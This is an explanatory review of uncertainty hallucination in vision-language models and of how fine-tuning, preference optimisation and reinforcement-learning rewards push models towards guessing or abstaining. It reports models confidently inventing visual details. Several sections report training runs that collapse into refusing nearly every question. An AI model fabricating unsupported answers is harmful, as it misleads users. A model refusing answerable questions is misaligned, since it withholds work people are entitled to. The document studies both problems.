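# Uncertainty hallucination in vision-language models and the effect of alignment training

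## What an uncertainty hallucination is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Like text-only language models, it sometimes produces fluent statements that nothing in its input supports, which researchers call hallucinations. An uncertainty hallucination is a hallucination that gives a definite answer to a question the image leaves open. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of an ordinary street, without signs or landmarks, and asks which city it shows. If the model replies "Lyon", that is an uncertainty hallucination, because the picture fits many other cities equally well and the reply doesn't indicate this.

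*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "uncertainty hallucination" and presented the error alongside two better-known ones. Developers can shape a model's responses in several ways after its initial training, but it is harder than it looks to establish whether any of them makes uncertainty hallucinations rarer. A model can stop inventing objects but still name the city in a photo that doesn't show which city it is. It can also refuse more questions without getting better at recognizing which ones can't be answered from the image.

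### How the model produces an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch. A connector, usually a small network called a projector, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion. They trained only the projector. GLM-5.2 had no native ability to process images and took in the patches exactly as if they were words.

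A vision-language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities always add up to one, and after the words "This photo shows the city of", some names will be more likely than others whatever the picture contains. No separate step checks whether the image contains the answer. The model produces "I can't tell from this picture" only if training has made that string of tokens likely at that point.

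Lee and colleagues measured how well the language model does without pictures by running their system on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, with and without the images. It scored 56.8% with them and 42.3% without, where random guessing would score 12.2%. On the accounting questions of a related benchmark, the images raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. The images did not help on the art questions, where accuracy was 63.3% without them and 56.7% with them.

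*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models outside exams by asking questions in 20 categories about an accompanying image without attaching one. Frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average, and most reached 90 to 100% when the prompt included instructions common in benchmark testing. The invented details included licence plates, expiry dates and locations. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour when the image was blank or showed something else. The stock versions of ten base models answered as though they had the evidence in 45 to 88% of these cases.

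Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and reserve "hallucination" for false detail about an input that exists. By that definition the Lyon answer is a hallucination, since the photograph is real and only the evidence about its location is missing. In both errors, though, the model relies on the question and what it learned in training, which can always supply a plausible answer.

### Three errors in one photograph

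He et al. classify hallucinations into three categories by cause, and a single photograph can illustrate all three. One such photograph might show a dining table with plates, knives and glasses on it but no fork, a lifelike toy dog on one of the chairs, and a plain white wall behind the table.

In a co-occurrence hallucination, a model reports an absent object because it usually appears with objects that are present. For example, the model may say there is a fork on a table that has none. The tabletop is in full view, so the image contains the evidence needed to correct the answer, and the model can often use that evidence if asked in the right way. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5 included a non-existent potted plant in a long caption, then answered no when asked directly whether the image contained one. In the paper's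 manual check, 94% of that model's "no" answers about the existence of objects were correct.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh et al., 2026) separates the effect of expectation from that of poor vision by asking models about objects in the picture, absent objects unrelated to the scene, and absent objects that would fit it. On one set of images, InternVL3.5-8B was right 98.6% of the time about present objects and 94.1% about unrelated absent ones, but only 64.9% about plausible absent ones. Since the model could rule out unrelated objects nearly every time, poor vision does not explain this drop. The model did even worse when the question assumed the missing object was there, such as by asking the colour of a chair in a room without chairs. It rejected the false assumption in only 41.6% of cases.

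If the model is asked what animal is on the chair and answers "a dog," that is a similarity hallucination, in which the model mistakes a thing in the image for another that looks like it. The evidence that would correct it is again in the picture, but in fine details such as a seam along the belly or the flat shine of plastic eyes. A sharper encoder helps. When He and colleagues compared two LLaVA models at lower and higher input resolution, the higher-resolution model was about three points more accurate on similarity questions but scored slightly lower on open questions.

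If a user shows a model a photograph of a blank white wall and asks which city it was taken in, the answer "Lyon" is an uncertainty hallucination. Even a perfect encoder could not correct this error, because the evidence lies outside the image, in a caption, a location tag or the photographer's memory. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, encountered this problem while assembling street photographs for a test of geolocation. A human and a vision model independently screened 429 candidate images, and the human rejected 65 that the model had accepted. The human checked whether anything in the frame identified a location, while the model rated qualities such as legibility, on which a sharp, well-lit photograph of a blank wall scores very well.

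The city answer also differs from the other two because it might be true. The other two are false, since there is no fork in the picture and the dog is a toy, but the photograph may have been taken in Lyon. Even if it was, the answer would still be an uncertainty hallucination, because the model asserted something that the available evidence cannot support. Measuring accuracy alone will therefore miss some of these errors, since a lucky guess counts as a success.

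A question is unanswerable when the image and any text the user supplies do not contain enough evidence to settle it. The same question about a city can therefore be answerable for one photograph and unanswerable for another. A user who adds "we spent the whole week in Porto" may also have supplied enough evidence to settle it. Zhang and Wang gave models a true but imprecise hint ("I took this photo near X") and compared the error of each answer with the distance between the hint and the real location. For illegible images, the median ratio of error to distance was 1.00, so the models were in effect repeating the hint. For legible images, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.69, which shows that the models were getting real information about the location from the scene.

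Other researchers classify hallucinations by content. Han and colleagues distinguish invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations, which works well for captions but leaves no obvious place for the city example. He and colleagues overstate their case when they describe uncertainty hallucination as overlooked until their work. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, already had a category for good images that do not show the answer. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, built a dataset of about 178,000 questions to separate what a model can answer from what it cannot. What He and colleagues add is a measurement of uncertainty hallucination alongside the other two types on one benchmark, CoSimUE.

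### Why a question stays open

He and colleagues trace open questions to three sources. The first is missing information, such as the name of a car's owner, the city, or whether two people in a picture are sisters. Each has a definite answer that someone knows. The second is visual ambiguity, where the subject of the question is in view but the picture is not enough to answer it, such as whether a white shirt is pure cotton, how tall a teddy bear is, or whether the flowers on a table are real. The third is subjective judgement, such as whether a car's colour scheme looks nice for its owner or whether a skateboard is expensive for the person riding it.

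Visual ambiguity complicates the claim that sharper vision cannot help. If the pixels show the weave of the shirt but the encoder blurs it, a better encoder will answer the question, because the image contained the answer. If the camera never recorded the weave, someone has to take another photograph or touch the cloth. An observer who sees only the model's answer cannot tell which of these happened.

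The question itself can also be unclear. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of ambiguous questions about images, uses "ambiguous" only for cases where people are answering different underlying questions, not for cases where visual information is missing. For example, "What is this?" is ambiguous when asked about a picture of a crowded shelf, even if the picture is sharp. The sensible response is to ask which item the user means.

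It is harder to say whether an opinion given in answer to a subjective question is a hallucination at all. *MoHoBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable visual questions, expects a truly honest model to refuse consistently across every type of unanswerable question, including subjective and philosophical ones. Models do badly by that standard, typically refusing fewer than 5% of subjective questions and in some cases almost none. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) takes a compatible position, classifying a refusal as based on evidence when the model declines because a judgement "cannot be visually grounded".

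Bhattacharya and colleagues treated opinions differently. To learn why ten people looking at the same picture give different answers, they sorted some 45,000 visual questions by the reasons for disagreement. They put questions about beauty, fashion sense or emotion in a separate category from those with insufficient visual evidence. This division seems better. If a user asks whether two colours go well together and the model says they do, the colours are in the picture and the reply claims no hidden fact. Two people can disagree about it without either having made anything up.

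The examples from He and colleagues only partly fit their label. Whether the colours look nice *for the owner* depends on the owner's taste, and whether the skateboard is expensive *for this rider* depends on its price and the rider's bank balance. A definite answer to either question asserts facts missing from the photograph, so "hallucination" fits. Because a plain aesthetic opinion doesn't do this, a low refusal rate on questions that ask only for one is weak evidence that a model hallucinates, and an average that mixes them with questions about cities and car owners will overstate the problem.

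### Uncertain questions and uncertain models

In this literature, "uncertainty" can refer to the question, when the image leaves the answer open, or to the model, when its probabilities spread over several different answers. Either kind can occur without the other. He and colleagues mean the first kind, and they point out that earlier work connecting hallucination with uncertainty mostly meant the second.

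A model can be sure of its answer to a question that the image leaves open. If shown the white wall twenty times, it might answer "Paris" every time, because Paris dominates the photographs it learned from. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) documents this pattern with ambiguous images. Semantic entropy is a common measure of a model's uncertainty, computed by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how evenly they spread over the groups. Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero, and an even split between two meanings gives log 2, or about 0.69. In one of the paper's examples, the image shows a bag that could pass for a pouch, and the model said "pouch" on every sample. After a slight change to the image, the same model answered "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". The original image was already ambiguous, but sampling answers to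 it repeatedly did not reveal that.

In the reverse case, the image determines the answer but the model is unsure of it. Bhattacharya and colleagues use counting the sheep in a full field as an example of a difficult question. If the photograph shows 43 sheep, a model may well spread its probability from 40 to 46. If it then answers 41, it has made an ordinary error about something visible. A filter that blocked low-confidence answers would block this one but allow "Paris". Differences of wording can also make a model look less certain than it is. Ta and colleagues show that measures based on the distance between sampled answers assign some uncertainty even when every answer means the same thing, as "sofa" and "couch" do.

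Statisticians have an older pair of terms for uncertainty, "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no further information removes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something and shrinks as one learns more. Chandu and colleagues applied these terms to questions about images. They class a question as epistemic if it needs knowledge from outside the picture, and as aleatoric if it asks about an unpredictable future event.

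The city question shows that the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is poorly defined. Chandu and colleagues class it as epistemic because more information would answer it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a school of thought that defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever no model could remove because the input lacks the necessary features. A white wall lacks them, so the question is aleatoric under that definition. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as arising from several valid answers and persisting even with perfect world knowledge. The city question meets only the second condition. It has one correct answer, but someone who knew every street on earth still could not place the wall.

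*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. In the proof's example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from a region where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit, but the model must predict a label in another region, where the label equals the bit. None of the uncertainty about that label is random, since anyone who knew the bit would know the label. Yet the uncertainty stays at exactly one bit however much data one gathers from the first region, while a single observation from the second removes it completely. Young calls such uncertainty mechanism-reducible, meaning that only data from somewhere else can remove it.

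Young's theorem concerns training data, whereas the wall example concerns information missing from the input, so the parallel is only an analogy, though a useful one. A location tag would identify the city, but another million photographs of white walls would not. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly note that in conversation, a question that looks too underspecified to answer can become answerable once the model asks the user for the missing detail. The model's reply should depend on which evidence would settle the question and whether the input contains it.

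### Two meanings of alignment

"Alignment" is just as ambiguous. In work on model architecture, it usually means cross-modal alignment, which is training that makes image features usable by the language model. The recipe in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) is typical. The researchers first train only the projector, on 558,000 image-text pairs, "for vision-language alignment". They then tune the projector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and responses.

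Alignment training is training after pretraining that shapes how a model responds, and it takes three main forms.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Lee and colleagues used 131,072 conversations about images for this step.
- Preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses, so that the preferred one becomes more likely than the rejected one. The most used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate model to score the responses. Khayatan and colleagues used a version of it with pairs in which the preferred response agrees with the image and the rejected one contains a hallucination.
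- Reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Lee and colleagues had their system attempt each of a set of mathematics problems, presented as images, eight times. Half of the maximum reward was for a correct final answer and the rest for producing some reasoning in the required format.

The two senses of alignment overlap in practice. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses also improves the language model's use of image features. Khayatan and colleagues call hallucination an alignment problem between image and text, and then treat it with preference optimisation.

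The difference matters most for reading He and colleagues, who conclude that effective alignment strategies reduce uncertainty hallucinations. Their "semantic alignment" covers the share of the model's parameters that developers tune and the quality of the tuning data. Their evidence includes a comparison of one model family after pretraining alone, after tuning a small set of added weights, and after tuning all of its weights. They classify instruction tuning of the language model and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training Claude on written principles, separately, under the language model's "training mechanism". Their conclusion therefore mostly concerns how thoroughly developers tune a model on images and text. It does not establish that preference optimisation or reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to name the city.

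## What training objectives reward when the evidence is missing

All three forms of alignment training change a model's probabilities to improve a score. The score's formula shows whether "Lyon" or "I can't tell from this picture" does better when the image doesn't settle the question. In supervised fine-tuning, which response does better depends almost entirely on the example responses.

### Imitating the examples

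The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the example response, so a model minimises the total loss by matching the proportions of responses in its data. Suppose 100 training examples ask which city an unmarked street is in, and 97 of the responses name a city while three say the picture doesn't show it. If nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups, the model with the lowest loss names a city 97% of the time. The loss doesn't measure whether the 97 images supported the names.

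Some widely copied recipes push the three refusals towards zero. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, used a language model to write conversations about photographs from captions and lists of object positions. The prompt asked only for questions with definite answers, about things one can see in the image or can confidently tell are absent. That rule allows "Is there a fork on the table?" with the answer "no", but it excludes the city question. Such data can therefore teach a model not to invent forks while containing almost no examples of missing evidence. The worked examples in the prompt include one exception, a question about whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill. The sample answer is that the photo can't settle it, but that cross-country is more likely because of a trail sign and the gentle terrain.

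*To See is to Believe* (2023) kept the definite-answers rule after switching to GPT-4V, which could see the photographs. *LLaVA-CoT* (2024), which trains models to reason in steps, filtered out cases where GPT-4o refused to answer or disagreed with the dataset's standard answer. This filter is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it also removes every justified refusal.

Including a few refusals in the training data may not help if they are paired with the wrong questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a text-only model, on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to questions outside the model's knowledge were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. They attribute this to learned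 blind guessing. When a model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still reduce the loss by learning which responses usually go with questions of that sort.

They then tried open-ended trivia questions. When they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, how often the model gave that answer did not depend on familiarity. A vision-language model trained to refuse on arbitrary images could likewise refuse familiar and unfamiliar images equally often.

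*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning to imitate text in pretraining produces errors even if every training example is true. The proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Birthdays are hard to classify because no pattern separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the training data badly. Like a birthday, the city in a photo of a white wall is hard to get right because no feature of the image separates Lyon from Porto.

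### What DPO does with a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from an older procedure that first trains a separate reward model on human preferences and then applies reinforcement learning. For one pair of responses, the loss is:

−log σ( β log [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] )

- x is the prompt. For a vision-language model, it consists of the question and the image.
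- w is the preferred response and l is the rejected one.
- π is the policy, meaning the model in training. π(w | x) is the probability it assigns to the whole response w, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
- β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. With a small β, the same preference moves the policy further.
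- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives the modelled probability that a judge prefers w to l, and the loss is minus its logarithm.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Each update makes w more likely and l less likely, with a larger step when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. The image enters the loss only through x, and no term measures whether the image supports w.

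When asked which city the photograph of the white wall shows, a reference model might give "This is Lyon" a probability of 10% and "The picture doesn't show which city this is" a probability of 2%. Suppose that after training with β = 0.1, the model gives them 5% and 8%. The loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.595 if the dataset labels the abstention as preferred, but rises to 0.803 if it labels "This is Lyon" as preferred. DPO can therefore make uncertainty hallucinations rarer or more common, depending on which pairs the developers collect.

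A small majority among the judges can greatly change the odds that the model abstains. The equations of Rafailov and colleagues imply that if a share q of judges prefers the abstention, the loss is lowest when the odds of abstaining rather than naming Lyon equal the reference odds multiplied by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β). In this example the reference odds are 1 to 5 and β is 0.1. If 60% of judges prefer the abstention, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the odds of abstaining become roughly 12 to 1. If 60% prefer "Lyon", the odds become about 1 to 290. These odds minimise the loss for a model that can fit each question separately, which real training only approximates.

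*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the majority of annotators usually favors a guess over an abstention, because annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The paper cites earlier work for this claim and does not measure it for questions about images. Still, there is no particular reason to expect abstentions to be preferred in an ordinary preference dataset.

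When preference pairs always favour abstention, a model can reduce its loss on them by declining whenever it reads "which city", even if the image shows the Eiffel Tower. *mDPO* (2024) describes a related shortcut in Bunny, a small vision-language model. After standard DPO, Bunny sometimes ignored the image and made an educated guess, or accepted a false description in the question. These individual examples do not show how common the behaviour is, but they do show that a model can ignore an image in its prompt.

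The obvious remedy is to add a pair that asks the same question about a photograph showing the answer, and to prefer the answer in that pair. The words of the question then no longer predict which response is preferred, so the model has to use the image to get both pairs right. In text-only training, the wrong balance between answering and declining can lower accuracy. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers on questions beyond its knowledge. On one test that mixes known and unknown facts, accuracy fell to 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods, because the model declined too often.

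### When a guess pays

The incentive to guess is easiest to calculate in reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the correct answer, and they apply the result to tests as well as training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an abstention below a passable answer containing a hallucination. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who use these scores to choose models and training methods will therefore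 tend to select the model that guesses, even if no single training step rewards guessing.

Penalizing errors can make abstaining score better than guessing. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should abstain below 50% confidence. With λ = 4, it should abstain below 80%.

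| Points for correct / abstaining / wrong | Average for a guess at 30% | At 70% | At 90% | Abstain below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | never |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 1 / 0 / −4 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the instructions of mainstream tests. To set the threshold at t, the examiner deducts t/(1 − t) points per error: 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 9 at 90%.

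Announcing the penalty isn't enough by itself to make models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer on tests of mathematics, medicine and science. Even with a penalty of 100 points, which makes abstaining the better choice below 99% confidence, the models almost never abstained and their error rates hardly changed. A stated confidence target would therefore have revealed these models' failure to abstain without correcting it.

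Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones. This gap matters because a model that had only become more reluctant to answer would have abstained often on both. A larger model showed the same pattern, less strongly, on competition mathematics, where raising λ from 0 to 10 cut errors from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

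A reward with only two values can also encourage abstention if abstaining earns the higher one. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response 1 point if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always scores 1, and no guess can score higher. Early stopping and a penalty for drifting from the original model kept the system from abstaining on everything. Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong answers to short factual questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

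### How a fixed reward collapses into abstention

The threshold works well only if the model can tell which questions it is more likely to get right. If it is equally unsure about all of them, it should answer every question when its average accuracy is above the threshold and none when it is below. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, saw nearly this behavior in Granite-3.3-2B, a small text model that got 46.8% of a set of medical multiple-choice questions right. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and varied the reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of −0.5, the break-even confidence is 25%, the same as the accuracy of random guessing among four options, and the model never abstained. At a reward of 0, where the break-even confidence is 50%, it abstained on 78% of questions, and at 0.3 it abstained on all of them. Qwen-3-4B,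 which started at 67.5% accuracy, abstained on only 41% at the same 0.3 reward. These differences are large, though the test set had only about 100 questions, too few for small differences to mean much.

Collapse can also happen when abstaining on every question is not the best policy. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the cause to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

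Suppose the model produces six wrong answers and two abstentions under the +1, 0, −1 reward. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 would barely change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. In a group with no correct answers, the push towards abstention is therefore about equally strong for any abstention reward higher than the reward for an error.

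Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only errors and abstentions, and Gao and colleagues found that these groups dominated the signal about when to abstain. As the model abstains more often, it attempts fewer answers and has fewer chances to find a correct one. In their runs with the smallest batches, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% abstention. All eight responses to a question then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. The model still had more to learn, since it answered 38.7% of the factual questions correctly before training, and training with a reward for correct answers alone raised that to 56.3%.

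Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained a text model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 0.05 for refusing. To maximize expected reward, the model should refuse only when it is less than 5% confident, but it refused 99.9% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 worked examples of searching, it refused only 24% of the time, even with a higher refusal reward of 0.2. That fits the explanation by Gao and colleagues, since a model already trained to search produces fewer groups without a correct answer.

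Adaptive rewards make the value of abstaining depend on the question. In KARL, if at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the plain reward of 1 or 0, so groups without a correct answer have no effect on training for that half. Llama 3.1 8B ended with 42.7% correct answers, 40.6% abstentions and 16.7% errors. The best run with a fixed three-way reward avoided complete collapse and ended with 34.9% correct answers, 53.6% abstentions and 11.5% errors. KARL therefore produced more correct answers but also more errors. The increase in errors was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, whose error rate was 24.2% with KARL and 5.1% with the fixed reward.

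Pan and colleagues use the success rate among attempts rather than whether any attempt succeeded. If a share p of the model's attempts are correct, they add 1 − 2p to the advantage of abstaining. One success in six attempts adds 0.67, and five successes in six subtract 0.67. They make this adjustment after GRPO computes its advantages, because changing the reward moved the group average and weakened the signal for rare correct answers. Their method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. The gain is modest and comes from a single training run.

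Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's success rate on each question before training and use it to set the reward for refusing, which they lower if the model starts refusing too much. With their preferred setting, the model that had collapsed under a reward of 0.05 refused 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right, compared with 49.3% when it was trained without any reward for refusing.

### From text to images

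All of these reinforcement learning experiments used text-only models. The reward calculations also apply to vision-language models, because expected reward depends on the chance of being right and the points for each outcome, regardless of the input. GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards, and the analysis of pretraining by Kalai and colleagues allows for multimodal data. However, the measured rates vary widely even between two text models trained in the same way, so they do not carry over to vision-language models.

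Training a model to abstain when the evidence is missing is harder than training it to abstain when its confidence is low. In the text experiments, most questions had a known answer, so the model's chance of being right was a reasonable guide to whether it should answer. But the answer to a question about an image can be easy to guess even when the image doesn't show it. Suppose a model is asked where a plain white wall is, and 60% of such walls in its training set were photographed in Paris. Answering "Paris" earns 0.2 points on average when λ is 1, so training favours the uncertainty hallucination. Raising λ to 4 makes abstaining the better choice, but it also causes over-refusal, because the model will decline to count the sheep in a clear photograph if it is only 60% sure of the number.

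Adaptive rewards can make this worse. KARL treats a question as solvable if at least one response in the group matches the recorded answer. Suppose the dataset records where the photographer stood, and each guess at the city has a 10% chance of being right. Then 57% of groups of eight independent guesses contain at least one correct guess, and any abstention in those groups earns −1. If the model instead chooses at random from four options, 90% of groups contain a correct guess. Pan and colleagues' method is less vulnerable, because it still favours abstaining at a success rate of 10%. A contradiction check like the one Chen and colleagues used would give "Lyon" full credit, since nothing in the picture of a white wall contradicts it.

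A more direct solution is to label the question as unanswerable and reward only abstention, so that even a guess that is probably right gets no reward. The model still has to learn which images call for abstention, and the text experiments suggest that this is hard to control. Zhang and colleagues made 30% of their training questions unanswerable and kept a plain right-or-wrong reward. When they started from the original model, refusals on the ordinary test questions rose to 52% and accuracy fell from 47% to 31%, but a model already fine-tuned on searching refused less than 2% of the time after the same training.

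Reinforcement learning also cannot strengthen a response that the model never produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite-3.3-2B initially said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. After Jha and colleagues trained it with a reward that made abstaining better than an error, it never said "I don't know". Fine-tuning it first on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" raised abstentions to 39% after reinforcement learning, but the model then answered fewer problems correctly than it had at the start.

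## Comparing models on all three kinds of error

Reward calculations and text-only experiments show how training could affect a model's willingness to name the city, but not how existing vision-language models behave. He and colleagues tested 16 of these models on CoSimUE and concluded in their abstract that effective alignment strategies reduce uncertainty hallucinations. Every model answered questions about visible objects and questions that can't be answered from the image, so the results are useful for checking whether models that handle one kind well also handle the other well, but they are much weaker evidence about what causes either ability.

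### How CoSimUE works

He and colleagues started with 500 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. They gave each photograph's caption to GPT-5 and asked for three objects that the caption didn't mention but that would probably appear in such a scene. They added these objects to the caption and had FLUX, an image generator, redraw the photograph to match, so a beach might gain a seagull. For similarity hallucinations, they kept the original caption and added a little random noise to FLUX's internal representation of the photograph, so that only fine details changed.

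Human screeners kept 502 of the generated images, rejecting those in which the edit had failed, the picture looked implausible or the background no longer matched. Annotators found visible defects in 37.3% of the generated images before this screening and 2.4% after it. The paper gives the number of generated candidates as 2,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, and its total of 1,012 images is ten more than the sum of its 500 originals and 502 edits.

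Of the 1,124 questions, 1,024 have a definite yes-or-no answer. These come in pairs that ask the same question about an original image and its edited version, and the edit always reverses the correct answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. A model that always answers yes gets half the questions right but no pairs, and a model that guesses at random gets 25% of the pairs on average. The published percentages imply 512 pairs, of which 338 test co-occurrence and 174 test similarity.

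The other 100 questions have no answer in the image. Fifty concern missing information, such as the city, 25 ask for a subjective judgement and 25 involve visual ambiguity. Each model answers once, with the software always picking the most probable token. Six language models then act as judges and rate how uncertain each answer sounds, from 0 for a definite statement to 1. The uncertainty score is the sum of the average ratings:

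U = Σᵢ (1/6) Σⱼ Mⱼ(rᵢ)

- rᵢ is the model's answer to question i, with i running from 1 to 100.
- Mⱼ(rᵢ) is the rating that judge j gives that answer.

The score therefore runs from 0 to 100, and He and colleagues count a higher score as better.

### Accuracy and hedging in 16 models

| Model | Pair accuracy (%) | Rank | Uncertainty score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 85.35 | 1 | 48.74 | 5 |
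| Qwen3-VL | 77.73 | 2 | 44.93 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.44 | 3 | 58.63 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 72.66 | 4 | 38.57 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.38 | 5 | 54.26 | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 65.63 | 6 | 60.03 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.16 | 7 | 70.03 | 1 |
| Qwen-VL | 58.01 | 8 | 4.49 | 16 |
| mPLUG-Owl-v3 | 44.73 | 9 | 23.55 | 10 |
| mPLUG-Owl-v2 | 32.62 | 10 | 13.35 | 13 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 31.84 | 11 | 8.96 | 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31.16 | 12 | 15.63 | 12 |
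| InstructBLIP | 29.10 | 13 | 11.28 | 14 |
| MiniGPT5 | 27.73 | 14 | 35.68 | 9 |
| MiniGPT4 | 26.37 | 15 | 45.24 | 6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-v1 | 20.12 | 16 | 18.39 | 11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest uncertainty score but the lowest pair accuracy of the six models released in 2025. GLM-4.5 was by far the best at identifying what was in the picture but ranked fifth on open questions. Qwen-VL, an older model, answered 58% of the pairs correctly and rarely expressed uncertainty.

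Models that are better at questions about visible objects also tend to hedge more on open questions. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, calculated for this report from the 16 models in the table, is +0.51, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here Σd² is 332.

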